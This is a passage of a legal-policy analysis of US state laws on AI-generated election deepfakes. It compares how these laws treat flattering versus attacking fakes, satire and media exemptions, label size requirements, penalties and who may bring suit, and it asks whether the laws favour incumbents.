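Montana's preamble gives five reasons for the law. Two concern elections and the spread of false information, and a third concerns the effect on voters' opinions of a candidate. The other two concern the person depicted. One compares a deepfake to a video of someone speaking under threat, and the other is the warning about officeholders' and candidates' reputations, which also mentions danger to the person's safety. The preamble describes the problem as "false, negative portrayals" and never mentions false, positive ones. It creates no offense by itself, but it supports the view that legislators were thinking partly of their own reputations.

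Adding officeholders to the definition of "candidate" changes little, because the person must still be on the ballot. The treatment of intent may matter more. The Montana Legislature defined a deepfake partly by its purpose, which must be to damage the reputation of the candidate or party shown "or otherwise deceive a voter". Combined with the phrase "should have known", this wording may make the law harsher on careless attacks than on careless praise.

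Suppose a challenger's committee finds a damaging fake video of the incumbent online, wrongly believes it is real, and pays to show it to voters. The committee may have broken the law without trying to deceive anyone, because it intends to injure the incumbent's reputation, as it would with a real video, and a judge might find that it should have checked. Now suppose the incumbent's supporters carelessly make the same mistake about a fake video in which the incumbent carries a child out of a burning house, and pay to promote it. They probably have not broken the law, because they don't intend to injure anyone's reputation and, since they believe the video is real, don't intend to deceive voters.

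A court could avoid this result by relying on the word "otherwise", which suggests that injuring a reputation counts only when it is a way of deceiving a voter. Both groups would then escape liability. Louisiana's penalty clause uses nearly the same phrase and raises the same problem. Its law also does not expressly require a distributor to know or suspect anything about the use of AI.

Montana's test for realism is also loosely written. One branch covers content that "appears to a reasonable person to depict" an event that did not occur. Read literally, this includes obvious jokes, such as a picture of a senator riding a dragon, because a reasonable person can see that it depicts something that did not happen. Legislators presumably meant content that would convince a reasonable person that the event had occurred. The law exempts satire, but a crude attack that isn't funny may not qualify.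 The other branch covers edits that give a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of the original, which could include the pride flags and pronouns that Accountability in State Government added to candidates' photographs.

Other parts of Montana's law are narrow. It applies only to people and groups "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor an election communication. The act does not define "official election capacity," but the phrase probably excludes someone who makes a meme at home and posts it for free. The law therefore threatens organized opponents, such as political committees, more than amateur satirists.

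### Attack and flattery

A deepfake can deceive voters by making a candidate look better as well as worse. A campaign might fabricate a cheering crowd, an act of bravery or a fluent speech in a language the candidate cannot speak. Many definitions cover such fakes poorly or not at all. Even Public Citizen, the laws' leading advocate, describes election deepfakes as fakes made "to damage that candidate's reputation and deceive voters". Louisiana placed its new rule in an older section of its election code that condemns "scurrilous, false, or irresponsible adverse comments" about candidates but not false praise.

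The statutes produce this asymmetry in two ways. Some apply only to fakes that harm a candidate, as Michigan's and California's did. Arizona's law, according to Goldberg, requires intent to injure the candidate's reputation. Others, such as Minnesota's and New Mexico's, exempt fakes whose subject has consented. In practice this exemption favors flattering fakes, because candidates will readily consent to those but hardly ever to an attack.

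A court could read "harm to a candidate" broadly enough to cover fakes that flatter someone. Michigan's text refers to the prospects of "a candidate", who need not be the person depicted, and in a two-person race a fake that wins votes for one candidate hurts the other's chances. The California Legislature seems to have had a similar reading in mind, because it wrote an exemption for candidates who portray themselves falsely and label the result. The exemption would have had little purpose if flattering self-portraits had always been lawful. But it also created a new imbalance, since a label alone could make a candidate's own fake lawful, while a critic's fake had to be both labeled and satirical.

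Other laws are more even-handed. Texas's law covered deceptive videos meant to "influence the result of an election", which would include flattering ones. Hawaii's law covered fakes that risked changing votes in either direction. Utah requires only an "intent to influence voting", according to Goldberg.

A ban that covers only attacks favors whichever candidate is attacked more. In many races that will be the one with a record in office, but the ban does not automatically favor incumbents. A challenger who cannot fill a hall may also gain more from a fake crowd, which the ban would allow, than an incumbent who can. Even where it does not help incumbents, such a law comes close to viewpoint discrimination because it burdens criticism but not praise.

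### Two images under three laws

In a hypothetical race, a state senator is seeking reelection. Six weeks before election day, the senator's campaign pays to distribute a realistic AI image of the senator addressing thousands of people in a town square. In the same week, a political committee that opposes the senator pays to distribute an equally realistic AI image of the senator accepting an envelope of cash. Neither event happened, and both groups know this. Neither image is a joke or carries a label.

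In New Mexico, the cash image meets every part of the offense. The committee knows that the image is false, the senator did not consent to it, and the committee intends to change votes by misleading people and is likely to succeed. The crowd image falls outside the definition because the senator consented to it. The campaign would not commit the offense even if it knew the image was false, intended to mislead people and changed more votes than the committee did.

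Michigan's law also clearly covers the cash image. For the crowd image, a prosecutor would have to argue that the campaign intended to harm the challenger's electoral prospects by taking away votes. The campaign would reply that it meant only to help the senator. The text allows either reading, and courts often resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

Montana's law covers the cash image because the committee intended to injure the senator's reputation. It probably also covers the crowd image, under "otherwise deceive a voter", because the campaign knew the event never took place.

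| Law | Does it cover the incumbent's fake crowd? | Does it cover the critic's fake bribe? |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | No, because the incumbent consented | Yes |
| Michigan | Uncertain | Yes |
| Montana | Probably, if the campaign meant to deceive voters | Yes, perhaps even if the critic honestly thought it was real |

The crowd image is harder to cover under these laws if the senator really spoke in the square to 40 people and the campaign used AI only to add thousands more. New Mexico and Michigan define a fake by what an individual falsely appears to say or do. Neither definition fits well here, because the senator's speech and conduct are real. Montana's language on a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" might still apply.

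Texas's law covers neither of the original two images as a still picture, but it would cover both if they were videos and the groups released them within 30 days of the election. Louisiana's law may also not cover either image, because it requires that the fake appear to replace "an individual's likeness" with the candidate's, which describes a face swap better than an image generated from scratch.

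### The defense of these definitions

Supporters can reply that almost every protection in these laws applies to challengers in the same words. If an incumbent's allies fabricated a picture of the challenger taking cash, the laws in New Mexico, Michigan and Montana would cover it as they cover the attack on the senator. The Sedition Act protected the president and Congress but not their opponents, and none of these nine laws makes that distinction. Louisiana's recall clause comes closest to benefiting only officeholders, but the benefit is minor.

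Supporters can also point to defamation law, which has long let people sue over false statements that damage their reputations but not over false praise. A legislature that bans only harmful fakes follows the same model and restricts less speech than one that also bans flattering fakes. Lawyers for the state of Hawaii conceded that "much of what Act 191 restricts would also constitute unprotected defamation", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*. If so, a challenger could already sue over many of the fakes these laws cover, though perhaps not quickly enough to affect the election.

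The comparison with defamation supports some of the laws better than others. Michigan's requirement of actual knowledge is at least as demanding as the standard officials must meet in a defamation case under *Sullivan*. Montana's "should have known" standard is less demanding, so an official could win under the deepfake law against a speaker whom *Sullivan* would protect. Hawaii's law differed from defamation law on harm. Judge Shanlyn Park, who struck it down, contrasted the actual or tangible harm that defamation and fraud usually require with the "speculative and unquantifiable" risk in the statute.

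Defamation law also has a different purpose, which is to compensate people whose reputations have suffered, so it has no reason to cover flattery. Legislators usually defend deepfake laws as protection for voters, and voters are deceived whether an imaginary crowd leads them to support the senator or an imaginary bribe leads them to oppose the senator. New Mexico's offense, which focuses on misleading voters, would fit that purpose well if legislators removed the consent requirement. Candidates could still use AI to dub a real speech into Spanish, as long as they did not intend to mislead anyone into thinking they spoke the language.

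## Exemptions for satire, news media, platforms and labeled material

A law that covers almost any convincing fake may still do little harm to critics if it exempts jokes, news reports and labeled material. But the exemptions in these laws protect some speakers much better than others, and they tend to protect individuals and small political groups least.

### Satire

The table shows how seven of the nine laws compared above treat satire. California appears twice because it rewrote its 2024 law after a judge struck it down. The new version, set out in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), took effect on September 19, 2026, in time for the November election.

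| Treatment of satire | Laws | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt without a label | Montana, Michigan, New Mexico | Satire that an official or judge does not recognize as satire |
| Exempt only with a label | California (2024) | Unlabeled satire that looks real |
| Exempt if a reasonable person would understand it as satire, or if labeled | California (2026) | Unlabeled satire that a reasonable person would take seriously |
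| No exemption | Hawaii, Minnesota, Texas | Any satire that otherwise meets the definition |

California's 2019 law exempted satire outright, as Stewart and Littau note. The April 2024 version of AB 2839 did too, according to the California Assembly Elections Committee's *AB 2839* (2024). The version that became law in September exempted satire only if the work carried the words "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with "image" or "audio" replacing "video" as needed (LegiPlex, *California Assembly Bill AB2839 Compare Versions*, 2024). Aaron Terr, in *FIRE statement on California's 'deceptive media' law*, compared this requirement to making a comedian announce every joke in advance.

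Under an outright exemption, someone who spreads a malicious fake can call it a joke after getting caught. The label condition addresses this problem, but it also applies to satirists who never meant to fool anyone.

Hawaii's legislature passed a law with no satire exemption, although another bill before the Hawaii Legislature (2024) contained one. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, asked a Senate committee to exempt parody and satire, according to a legal complaint quoted by the Hawaii Free Press (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers say legislators rejected such requests (The Washington Times, 2026). Both accounts come from the side that sued to overturn the law, but the final text is consistent with them.

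The state's lawyers argued that the law did not need an exemption for satire because it covered only fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe, and satire is by definition not believable. The judge disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), noting that people had mistaken satirical articles by The Babylon Bee, one of the plaintiffs, for real news.

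The state was right about obvious jokes, because a law that covers only convincing fakes allows a picture of a senator riding a dragon with or without a satire exemption. The exemption matters for deadpan satire that could fool a reasonable person, which Hawaii's law did not protect. Montana's exemption may matter more, because its loose test for realism could otherwise cover even the dragon picture.

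By the same reasoning, California's new exemption has a weakness. The law covers material that would look authentic to a reasonable person, then exempts material that a reasonable person would understand as satire. Few works can meet both descriptions, though a clip that looks genuine by itself but appears on a well-known comedy account might. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition, two free-speech groups, objected that the Constitution protects satire "regardless of whether a person gets the joke". Their letter appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025), in which committee staff also doubted that the change would be enough to save the law.

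Texas and Minnesota have no satire exemption either, but the Texas law is less likely to apply to satirists. It requires that a video be made "with the intent to deceive", and a comedian who expects the audience to get the joke has no such intent. Minnesota requires only an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, which many political satirists have. Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody, also sued over Minnesota's law, which his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) called "even more sweeping and punitive" than California's. That is fair on satire, since Minnesota does not exempt even labeled satire. But California's law was broader in other respects, because it also covered fakes of voting machines and polling places.

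### Why an undefined exemption helps late

The Montana Legislature exempted "a deepfake that constitutes satire or parody" without defining either word. Suppose a political committee pays to promote a realistic AI video in which Montana's governor answers a question about potholes by proposing to stock them with trout. The committee thinks this is plainly satire. The governor's campaign says that the video fabricates a candidate's words and that some voters believed them.

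The campaign can still file a complaint despite the exemption, and the state's commissioner of political practices or a judge then has to decide whether the video is satire. As under Ohio's older law against false statements, the committee may have to hire a lawyer to defend the video and may not win until after the vote.

A legal definition of satire would settle some cases in advance, but probably not those involving close imitations. Satire works by resembling what it mocks, and a better imitation is easier for its target to call a fraud. People also disagree about what is funny, and they tend to be less amused by jokes about their own side.

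The Georgia bill that died in 2024 went further and exempted all "activities protected by the First Amendment". Stewart and Littau call this circular, since the Constitution already protects those activities. The exemption would have been little use to a meme maker, who would have had to predict how a court would apply the First Amendment to know what the bill allowed.

An undefined exemption is still better than none, because it gives a commissioner a reason to dismiss a weak complaint early and may discourage candidates from complaining about obvious jokes.

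### Broadcasters, news outlets and platforms

Federal law often requires broadcast stations to air candidates' ads and forbids the stations to edit them. Without an exemption, a station could break a state's deepfake law by obeying federal law. The Minnesota Legislature exempted only broadcasters and cable systems in this position. A Minnesota news program that shows a deepfake in order to debunk it has no exemption. It has to rely on its reporters not intending to injure a candidate or influence the election.

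Montana and California give the news media more protection. In both states, a station may show a deepfake in a genuine news program if it tells viewers that the material may be, or is, false. Stations may also run paid ads containing deepfakes, though California sets conditions, such as telling advertisers about the rules. California also exempts newspapers, magazines and online publications that "routinely" carry news and commentary, if they state clearly that the fake is inaccurate. Hawaii's law had no exemption for newspapers, but it applied only to material that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot question, so it mostly didn't cover ordinary reporting.

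Ordinary people who debunk fakes have less protection. Terr warned that under California's 2024 law, someone who shared a deepfake to point out that it was fake could be breaking the law. That person would know the deepfake was false, which was enough to meet the law's requirement of malice. But the law would not have applied if the word "FAKE" were written across the picture, because a reasonable person would no longer take it as authentic. Someone who put the warning only in a caption would have been less safe.

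Montana and California exempt websites and apps that host other people's posts. Hawaii also exempted them unless they knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a resident of the state. California's separate 2024 law for large platforms exempted satire, as Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) explains. A platform could therefore leave an unlabeled parody online without breaking that law, while the person who posted it could be sued under the California law that exempts hosts.

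#### How Hawaii's list of exempt companies grew

Hawaii's bill began with a narrow exemption and gained new ones as it moved through the legislature.

1. An early draft, the Hawaii Legislature's *S.B. No. 2687*, exempted only broadcasters that federal law required to run an ad unedited.
2. In March 2024 Charter Communications, the state's largest cable company, asked legislators to exempt any "broadcaster, cable operator, or streaming service" that had not helped create the fake. Its testimony accompanies the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2024).
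3. The next draft, the Hawaii Legislature's *SB2687 HD1* (2024), adopted Charter's proposal almost word for word.
4. On March 28 CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology and communications companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The Hawaii Legislature's *SB2687 HD2* (2024) then added online platforms to the list.
5. The final act, the Hawaii Legislature's *Distribution of materially deceptive media; prohibited; penalties*, also exempted cloud companies and the developers of the tools used to make fakes.

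The companies had good arguments. Charter said that it carried thousands of hours of ads on hundreds of channels and had no technology to detect deepfakes in them. But satirists also had a good argument, which the film studios apparently made for them without success. The state's public defender warned that people have a First Amendment right to attack candidates, but did not get the bill shelved either. This looks more like ordinary lobbying, in which organized industries get the wording they want, than like incumbents protecting themselves. It may have helped incumbents anyway, because the law applies mainly to people who make political attacks and hardly at all to the companies that carry them.

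#### Who remains exposed

Exempting carriers also helps the people whose messages they carry. A company that earns a small fee from an ad has little reason to risk a penalty for it, so liable carriers would probably refuse any doubtful ad, as the Ohio billboard owner did in the Driehaus case.

An exemption does not remove this pressure entirely. Charter told Hawaii's legislators that it removes an ad when it receives a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the ad is defamatory or otherwise illegal. Federal law gives candidates some protection by stopping stations from censoring their ads, but it doesn't protect independent groups this way, so a letter from an officeholder may be enough to get their ads taken off the air.

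These exemptions therefore protect independent groups, small committees and individuals least. Dawn O'Brien, the other plaintiff in the Hawaii case, had about 7,500 followers on Facebook and wanted to post AI images opposing Governor Josh Green, who had signed the law. O'Brien was not a broadcaster or a platform, so labeling was the only safe way to post convincing fakes. Montana's law mostly spares individuals who post for free, so small political committees are the most exposed there.

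Incumbents also have supporters in these groups, including volunteers, friendly committees and fans who make memes. The exemptions favor incumbents only to the extent that challengers depend more than incumbents do on such supporters and less on professional campaigns and news coverage. That seems likely in local races, where many challengers have no paid staff, but less likely in a Senate race between two well-funded candidates.

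### Candidates who depict themselves

California's 2024 law exempted candidates who made fakes of themselves. In Mind Matters' *California*, the lawyer Richard Stevens argues that this created a double standard. He writes that the law allows a candidate to post a fake video of himself in a general's uniform, negotiating the release of hostages. He does not mention that the exemption required the candidate to label the video "This video has been manipulated" throughout, in letters as large as any others on the screen.

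Stevens may still have been right about the result, because the 2024 law covered only harmful fakes. A court might have found that the flattering video of the general needed no exemption and therefore no label. The 2026 version closes most of this gap by covering any fake of a candidate that "would be material to a voter's electoral decisions", whether it makes the candidate look better or worse. A candidate's fake of themselves still needs a label, but the candidate may now use the one California already requires on political committees' AI ads: "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence".

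The new version was written with negative portrayals as well as flattery in mind. Its findings now warn of "false, negative impressions" that could permanently damage a candidate's or elected official's reputation, language close to that in Montana's preamble. But the operative rule, which is what a court would enforce, is more even-handed than the findings.

The rewrite also changed the rules for critics. Under the 2024 law, a label did not make a serious fake of an opponent legal. Under the 2026 text, either a label or passing the reasonable-person test is enough, and the label clause does not say that the work must be satirical. Read literally, it lets a committee distribute a fake video of a governor accepting a bribe if the video is labeled as satire. A court might reject that reading. If a court accepted it, critics would have nearly as much freedom as candidates who depict themselves,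 but they would have to call their work satire even when it was not.

### How much space a label takes

Label rules that look similar can impose very different burdens. Montana requires a video's label to take up at least 4 percent of the picture's height. California's 2024 law and Hawaii's law required the label to be at least as large as the largest other text. Colorado has nearly the same rule, according to Larkin, while New Mexico and Alabama require only that the label be easy to read.

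Consider a standard video frame, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, with a mock campaign slogan in letters 200 pixels high.

| Law | Size rule | Minimum size in this video |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | 4% of the picture's height | 43 pixels |
| California (2026) | 4% of the height or width, whichever is less | 43 pixels |
| California (2024) and Hawaii | As large as the largest other text | 200 pixels |

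In most typefaces a letter is about half as wide as the type is high, so 200-pixel text fits about 19 characters on a line. California's satire label for a video has 65 characters, including spaces and punctuation, so it would need four lines. Even with no gaps between them, those lines would fill 800 of the frame's 1,080 pixels of height, or 74 percent. The label would also have to stay on screen for the whole video. If the satirist removed the slogan, a small readable label would be enough. The rule therefore burdened parodies of campaign ads most, because they tend to copy the large slogans of real ones.

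Hawaii's rule worked in a similar way for still images. One picture O'Brien planned to post showed Governor Green holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled", which is 24 characters long. A label such as "This image has been manipulated by technical means and depicts conduct that did not occur" is 89 characters long, so at the same size it would take almost four times as much space as the joke. If O'Brien had made the picture by editing an existing photograph, he would also have had to state in the label where to find the original.

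Montana's 43 pixels are much easier to accommodate. Federal rules already require television ads to state who paid for them in letters 4 percent of the picture's height, though that statement has to appear for only four seconds. But Montana's required wording for a video is 146 characters long, and the statute can be read as applying the 4 percent either to each letter or to the whole label. If it applies to each letter, the label needs two lines and takes up about 8 percent of the picture's height. In a vertical phone video, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, it would need six lines and take up about 24 percent. If it applies to the whole label, much smaller letters would do.

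### Spoken labels

Montana requires a spoken label to last at least eight seconds, which is more than half of a 15-second radio ad, 27 percent of a 30-second ad and 13 percent of a 60-second ad. The required statement has 22 words, so reading it at an ordinary pace takes about eight seconds anyway.

A label of fixed length burdens a campaign more if it can afford only short ads. An eight-second label leaves 22 seconds for the message in a 30-second ad, which raises the cost of each remaining second by 36 percent. In a 60-second ad, the increase is 15 percent. If incumbents use their larger budgets to buy longer ads than challengers, the rule slightly favors them. Either campaign can avoid the cost by not using a deepfake.

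For audio, California's 2024 law required a shorter label but made the speaker read it at both the beginning and the end. Candidates who faked their own voice had to use a five-word label ("This audio has been manipulated"). At the same reading pace, saying it twice took about 3.6 seconds, or 12 percent of a 30-second ad. The 11-word satire label took eight seconds, or 27 percent. A governor could therefore fake their own speech and give up less than half as much time as a comedian parodying it. California kept both labels in 2026, so this difference remains for satirists who choose to label their work.

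### What the labels say

A label's wording affects how a work comes across and how much space is left for it. Stewart and Littau quote Wisconsin's "Contains content generated by AI", which describes how an ad was made without calling it false. California's "manipulated" sounds more like an accusation. Montana requires advertisers to declare that the work "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", which few campaigns would want to say about their own ad, even one that used AI to illustrate a real event.

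Montana's label can also be untrue. The law covers fakes made with any digital technology, but the only label it accepts says that artificial intelligence "significantly edited" the work. A committee that slowed down real footage, as in the 2019 Pelosi video, would have to attribute a person's edit to AI. Delaware's label, "altered or artificially generated", avoids this problem.

### The case for labels

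A label requirement leaves the message lawful. A challenger who makes a convincing video of the governor burning tax money may have to withdraw it under Minnesota's ban, but could keep showing it with the label under a label law. A label also gives more certainty than a satire exemption, because anyone can copy the required words and check the size of the letters before publishing, without guessing whether an official will consider the video satire. This particularly helps volunteers who have no lawyer.

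Courts have long accepted disclosure rules in campaign finance. The Supreme Court struck down spending caps in *Buckley* but upheld a requirement to report campaign donors. In *Citizens United*, which freed corporations and unions to spend on election ads, eight of the nine justices voted to keep the rule that ads must say who paid for them. Stewart and Littau consider labels the part of the deepfake laws most likely to survive in court. They argue that a deepfake label should deter fewer speakers than a donor list does, because it reveals how a work was made rather than who supports the speaker. The judge who first blocked California's 2024 law suggested that a narrower label might be constitutional.

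The comparison between deepfake labels and campaign finance disclosures works better for serious fakes than for satire. A disclosure of who paid for an ad doesn't comment on the ad's content, whereas a deepfake label tells viewers not to believe what they are seeing. Viewers need that information when a fake video shows a politician taking a bribe, but on a parody the label can spoil the joke, and viewers who already understood it learn nothing.

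Labels also depend on the honesty of the people who apply them. Someone who wants to deceive voters will leave the label off and may be anonymous or abroad. Stewart and Littau cite the legal scholar Alexandra Tushman's warning that a deceiver could release two versions of a video, label the genuine one "manipulated" and leave the fake unlabeled. Voters who had learned to rely on labels would then believe the fake.

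## Penalties and who may bring a case

Someone who leaves the label off an AI-made political ad in Michigan may face a $250 fine. In Maryland, a political deepfake can bring five years in prison even if it is labeled. Whether such penalties protect incumbents depends partly on who can seek them, who decides the case, and how much the accused must spend before the decision.

### From a court declaration to five years in prison

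The table lists the laws in order of the maximum penalty for a first violation. Where it shows both a prison term and a fine, a court can impose both.

| Law | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, HB 2394 | Declaration that the item is a fake | The same |
| Michigan, label rule | $250 | $1,000 each |
| Wisconsin | $1,000 | $1,000 each |
| Oregon | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Montana | Civil penalty under the general campaign law | Second: 6 months, $500. Third: 2 years, $5,000 |
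| Michigan, ban on deceptive fakes | 90 days, $500 | 5 years, $1,000 |
| Minnesota | 90 days, $1,000 | 5 years, $10,000 |
| Texas | 1 year, $4,000 | The same |
| Maryland | 5 years, $5,000 | The same |

The Oregon figure comes from Larkin, who adds that New Mexico and Alabama also treat a first offense as a misdemeanor and a second as a felony. These labels are a poor guide to severity, since Maryland's misdemeanor carries a maximum prison term two and a half times that of Montana's felony. Minnesota also has a middle tier, of 364 days and $3,000, for people who distribute a deepfake with intent to cause violence or bodily harm.

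Small fines can add up. The Michigan Legislature made each unlabeled ad "distributed or aired to the public" a separate violation. If each airing counts separately, a campaign that ran one unlabeled ad 50 times could owe $49,250. The Wisconsin Legislature limited its fine to intentional violations, so a volunteer who forgot the label would not be fined.

A flat fine of $1,000 means little to a Senate campaign that spends millions, but it could take most of a school board candidate's budget. Colorado partly avoids this problem because some of its penalties, according to Larkin, start at 10 percent of what the advertiser spent on promotion. The penalty would be at least $200 for $2,000 of promotion and at least $200,000 for $2 million.

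### Did a Texas court strike down the deepfake offense?

In September 2024, a Texas appellate court struck down a subsection of the state's election code that is in the same section as the deepfake law. Reason's *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech* mistakenly reports that the court declared the deepfake law itself unconstitutional.

Section 255.004 of the Texas *Election Code* contains several offenses. Subsection (b) covers campaign messages that misstate their source, and subsection (d), which legislators added in 2019, covers deepfake videos. Prosecutors used (b) against John Stafford, a Democratic activist and former city council candidate in Plano, over text messages that seemed to come from a Republican campaign. In *Ex Parte Stafford* (2024), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, struck down (b) but did not rule on (d). Both still appear in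 the published code, so someone who reads only the code could think (b) is in force.

The sentence Reason quotes from the ruling is about the phrase "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", which also appears in subsection (d). The judges thought this phrase could cover almost any political speech. They also objected to leaving political speakers at the mercy of a prosecutor's "sense of humor", a worry that applies equally to a deepfake law with no satire exemption.

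But the court objected to three other phrases in (b) that are not in (d), and objected that (b) covered true statements. The deepfake offense in (d) covers only deceptive videos of events that did not happen. According to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024), the lone dissenter, Judge Kevin Yeary, argued that lying about a message's source may be a kind of fraud that the First Amendment does not protect. Prosecutors could make that argument more easily about a deceptive video. *Stafford* therefore gives a future defendant a good argument against (d) but leaves the offense in force.

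### Losing office in Minnesota

For a politician, losing a nomination or office may be a heavier penalty than prison or a fine. When a Minnesota court convicts a candidate for state or local office under the deepfake law, it must also declare that the candidate has forfeited the nomination or office. The law also bars the candidate from being appointed to that office afterward.

State senator Erin Maye Quade proposed the forfeiture rule in 2024, the year after the original law passed. KSTP's *Lawmakers already looking to strengthen new deepfake law* reported that the rule would also make sitting officials give up their positions. A Minnesota House version of the bill extended forfeiture, with some exceptions, to offenses that other people commit with the candidate's "knowledge, consent, or connivance", so a candidate could not avoid it by asking a friendly committee to distribute a deepfake.

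This rule is hard to explain as self-protection, because the legislators who passed it put their own seats at risk, while most incumbents could easily pay a $1,000 fine. But the rule can also help an incumbent, since a challenger who wins the seat and is then convicted of distributing a deepfake during the campaign would lose it. The rule does not apply to candidates for Congress, and it has no effect until a prosecutor wins a conviction.

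### Who may start a case

In most states a candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for or sponsored it, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an overview from the law firm Wiley Rein. States differ on who else can go to court.

| Who can go to court | Laws |
|---|---|
| The depicted candidate or election official | New Hampshire |
| An "aggrieved" candidate, or the party representing that candidate | Montana |
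| The depicted person, any candidate whom the fake injures, and government lawyers | Minnesota |
| The same groups, plus organizations that represent deceived voters | Michigan, Hawaii (2024) |
| Any recipient of the deepfake | California (2024) |
| Only the state | Maryland, Texas |

New Hampshire's rule fits the self-protection critique best. If a governor released a fake video of themselves rescuing flood victims, only the governor could ask a court to stop it. Minnesota and Michigan also let an opponent sue over a fake that hurts the opponent's chances. But Minnesota exempts fakes made with consent, so the governor's video would still be protected there.

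Montana's law counts officeholders as candidates, which may matter more for who can sue than for what the law bans. Any "aggrieved" candidate can sue, and that may include an officeholder who is not on the ballot. A governor midway through a term could try to sue over a fake of an ally, but would first have to persuade a judge that the fake had wronged the governor too.

California's 2024 law let any recipient of a prohibited deepfake sue, even if no politician had objected. Reason calls this a "bounty hunter" provision because it invited millions of social media users to sue people who make political memes. An official could also leave the lawsuit to supporters and avoid looking thin-skinned. Challengers' supporters had the same right, but incumbents usually have more supporters who follow politics closely enough to use it.

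Maryland gives candidates no right to sue. Its state election administrator must publish corrections of false information about voting procedures, election results or voting rights, and can seek a court order to remove such information from a website. The state elections board can also sue to recover the cost of correcting it. These powers protect voters, but they do not cover a deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe. That candidate has to persuade a prosecutor to act, which an incumbent may find easier than a challenger does.

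### Elected prosecutors and appointed commissioners

Voters elect the attorneys general of Minnesota, Montana and Michigan and the local prosecutors who would bring most criminal cases. These officials therefore belong to parties, run for reelection and often seek higher office. An attorney general running for governor could have to decide whether to act on a deepfake of their opponent. But because elected prosecutors are independent of other officials, they can also pursue incumbents. In North Carolina, a local prosecutor's office sought charges against the sitting attorney general, Josh Stein, under the state's older law against campaign lies.

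In Texas, a district or county attorney can now bring a deepfake charge without first going through the Texas Ethics Commission. The commission's members come equally from the two major parties, and it can refer a case to prosecutors only if six of its eight members agree. In 2024 the Court of Criminal Appeals held that prosecutors of campaign offenses needed such a referral or had to wait until the commission finished its own civil process. The court reversed itself in August 2025 in *Ex Parte Charette* (2025). It had also ruled that the state's attorney general could not prosecute election crimes unless a local prosecutor asked, and Votebeat (2025) reported in March of that year that some Republican legislators were trying to change this.

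*Charette* also shows how long a criminal case can last. Robbie Gail Charette ran for a county judgeship in 2018, and a grand jury later charged her with offenses that included misstating the source of campaign messages and claiming an office she did not hold. Seven years after the campaign, the courts were still deciding whether prosecutors could proceed. Neither Charette nor Stafford held the office at stake. This fits the idea that these laws are mostly used against outsiders, but two cases are very little evidence.

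Montana and Wisconsin send complaints to appointed officials first. Montana's governor appoints the commissioner of political practices for a six-year term after legislative leaders of both parties suggest names. The state Senate then confirms the choice. In Wisconsin, the leaders of the two parties in each legislative chamber choose four of the Ethics Commission's six members, and the governor nominates the other two. Maryland's governor appoints the elections board and the state prosecutor.

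Officeholders thus choose the people who decide whether someone has unlawfully attacked an officeholder. Dividing the seats between the parties, as Wisconsin does, makes it harder for one party to use a commission against the other, but it protects challengers and outsiders less if incumbents of both parties share an interest in suppressing attacks. A fixed term gives Montana's commissioner some independence from the governor, who does not get to decide each year whether to reappoint the commissioner.

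### One lawsuit in Montana

Suppose a Montana state senator with a campaign fund of $200,000 sues a volunteer committee that has $20,000. The committee has paid to distribute an AI image of the senator asleep in the legislature while a bill fails. It says that the image is satire, and the senator says that it is a lie. The Montana Legislature set out these steps:

1. The senator sues in court and can also complain to the commissioner. Neither case has to wait for the other.
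2. If the senator shows present or ongoing harm, the court must put the case ahead of everything else before it. The committee may have only days to find a lawyer and prepare a defense.
3. The senator must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a harder standard than the one in most civil cases, which is that a claim is more likely true than not.
4. If the senator succeeds, the court must forbid the violation and order the committee to pay the senator's costs and reasonable attorney fees. The senator does not have to show any financial loss.
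5. If the senator does prove a loss, the committee must also pay for it, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish.

An expedited hearing may be a challenger's only way to stop a real fraud before the vote, but it is hard for a committee with no lawyer on call to handle.

Suppose that each side spends $15,000 on lawyers. What each finally pays depends heavily on the state's fee rule.

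| Fee rule | The candidate who sued wins | The accused wins |
|---|---|---|
| Montana: a winning plaintiff recovers fees | The accused pays $30,000 | Each pays $15,000 |
| California (2024): the winner recovers fees | The accused pays $30,000 | The candidate pays $30,000 |
| Michigan: a judge may award fees to a winning plaintiff, or to the accused if the complaint is frivolous | The accused pays $15,000 to $30,000 | Each pays $15,000, or the candidate pays up to $30,000 |
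| Arizona: HB 2394 has no rule on attorney fees | Each normally pays $15,000 | Each normally pays $15,000 |

Under Montana's rule, the committee spends three-quarters of its budget even if it wins, while the senator spends 7.5 percent. If the committee loses, it owes $30,000 for lawyers and perhaps $10,000 in punitive damages, which together are twice its budget. Even with a good satire defense, a sensible treasurer might withdraw the image after the first letter from the senator's lawyer.

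Montana's fee rule threatens poorly funded critics who are sued, but it also helps poorly funded candidates who are the victims of deepfakes. Suppose the senator's allies distribute a fake video of a challenger who has only $20,000. A lawyer may take a strong case for little money up front because the allies will have to pay the challenger's legal fees if the challenger wins. A challenger who loses does not have to pay the allies' legal fees, whereas a losing plaintiff would under California's rule.

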